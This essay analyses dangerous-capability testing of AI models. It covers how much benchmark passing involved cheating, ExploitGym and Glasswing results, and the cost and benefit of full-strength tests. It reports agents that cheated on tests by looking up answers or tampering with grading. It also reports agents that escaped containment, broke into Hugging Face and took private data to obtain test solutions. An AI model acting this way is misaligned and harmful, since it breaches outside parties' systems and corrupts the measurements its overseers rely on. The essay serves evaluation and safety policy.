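Suppose a model passes 60% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. It then passes only about 38% of the tasks without cheating. A second model passes 45%, with cheating in only 5% of its passes, so it passes about 43% without cheating. The published ranking would put the first model ahead, even though the second passes more tasks without cheating.

The share of tasks a model solves without cheating is a lower bound on what it can solve, because a model that cheated on a task might have solved it properly if it had kept trying. This share also leaves out any hacking ability the model showed by cheating, which is very little if it looked up an answer online but a great deal if it broke into the grading system. The agents that reached Hugging Face failed their assigned tasks, but they demonstrated a more alarming ability than solving those tasks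 would have.

ExploitGym is a milder example of the problem. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but in 69 cases it used a different flaw from the one assigned. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 of 210 cases. Wang and colleagues excluded these cases from the main score, which makes sense for measuring how dangerous one particular flaw is, but a measure of how dangerous the model is should include them, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

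Testers should therefore publish three counts: solutions by the intended route, break-ins by another route, and passes that involved looking up the answer or tampering with the test. Safety teams could then treat the second and third as findings instead of errors. The third would also show how often the model went beyond its instructions, which a single pass rate does not.

### What defenders got in return

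The largest protective benefit comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. The project has found more than 10,000 flaws. Testing helped indirectly, because a company that had not measured the model's hacking ability would have had less reason to restrict it and let defenders use it first.

Those flaws remain dangerous until someone repairs them, and maintainers were already struggling with the number of reports. A list of 10,000 unrepaired flaws would also be very valuable to a thief.

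Defenders had about five months before GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, showed comparable ability. If maintainers had received all 10,000 reports on the first day, they would have had to fix about 67 a day to finish in that time. In the May results, GLM-5.1, an earlier model in the same series, solved only four of the ExploitGym tasks.

Those five months are a strong argument for testing closed models at full strength. Attackers can run open-weight models without filters, so a full-strength test of a closed model shows, as a test with filters on cannot, which capabilities will soon be freely available.

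Open models help defenders too. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that a Chinese open model helped Hugging Face respond to the break-in. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cyber models only afterwards. A programme that gives defenders first use of a powerful model protects the organizations it includes, and OpenAI's programme had not included Hugging Face.

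The tests also uncovered flaws directly. Astra found two previously unknown flaws while working through the newer ExploitBench tasks, and more in the experts' tests of a browser and an operating system. Irregular found others, including one that let strangers read and change data in a widely used cloud database. OpenAI and Irregular have been reporting the flaws to the software's makers. Even the July incident, though its benefits don't excuse breaking into another company, exposed weaknesses that a criminal might otherwise have found first.

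### Whether the tests paid for their risk

The trade-off can be written as:

net benefit = p × B − q × D

A test is worth running if pB > qD, where p is the chance that the test changes a decision, B is the harm that the change prevents, q is the chance that the model escapes, and D is the damage it would then do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has a 10% chance of preventing $30 million of harm and a 5% chance of causing $40 million of damage. The expected benefit is $3 million and the expected cost is $2 million, so the test is only just worth running. If better containment makes an escape 100 times less likely, the expected cost falls to $20,000.

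All four quantities probably rise as models get better at hacking. Testers can learn more from a stronger model, but it is also more likely to escape and can do more damage if it does. Past success is therefore weak evidence that the next test will be worth its risk, unless containment improves at least as fast as the models.

On the available evidence, testing at full strength has probably been worth the risk. The results contributed to Astra's delayed release and stronger safeguards, and to restrictions on Mythos Preview that gave defenders a head start. The known damage from the escapes was limited. OpenAI reports that the agents obtained a small amount of private data from Hugging Face, and that its own customers' data was unaffected.

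This judgement applies to the practice as a whole, not to the July test. OpenAI could have learned the same things about its models with the monitors running, so most of the danger was avoidable. It was also partly luck that the damage was limited, since the agents were trying to get test solutions. Agents with the same access and a different goal could have done far more harm.

The judgement also covers only the risk of running the test. Publishing the harness creates a separate risk, because other developers can train on it, as Xiaomi's work with *CyberGym* suggests. A laboratory or government institute can test at full strength without publishing the harness. Keeping the tests off internet-connected machines as well would make Hugging Face and the customers of other cloud companies safer.

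### Evidence that would settle it

A laboratory could run one model on the same tasks with no safeguards, with monitors that can stop a run, and with the full production set-up. It could then compare how many tasks the model solves and how many times it tries to attack other systems in each case. If the model solves just as many tasks with monitoring, nobody has a good reason to test a strong model without it. But if monitoring lowers the score substantially, perhaps because false alarms interrupt legitimate work, testers have to choose between safety and accuracy.

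Laboratories would also need to report how many full-strength tests they run, because outsiders can't calculate how often a test goes wrong from the number of known escapes alone. Five escapes would be alarming in 500 runs, but in five million they would suggest that the precautions usually work. Laboratories should also count near misses, such as the unauthorized internet access that OpenAI's team noticed in May.

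To show how much the testing protected people, Anthropic and the maintainers could publish how many of the Glasswing flaws they had repaired before GLM-5.3 appeared, and how many of the remaining flaws attackers later exploited. If most of the serious flaws were repaired in time, five months of notice was worth a considerable risk. If most were still open, slow repair was the limiting factor, and funding maintainers would protect people more than another test.
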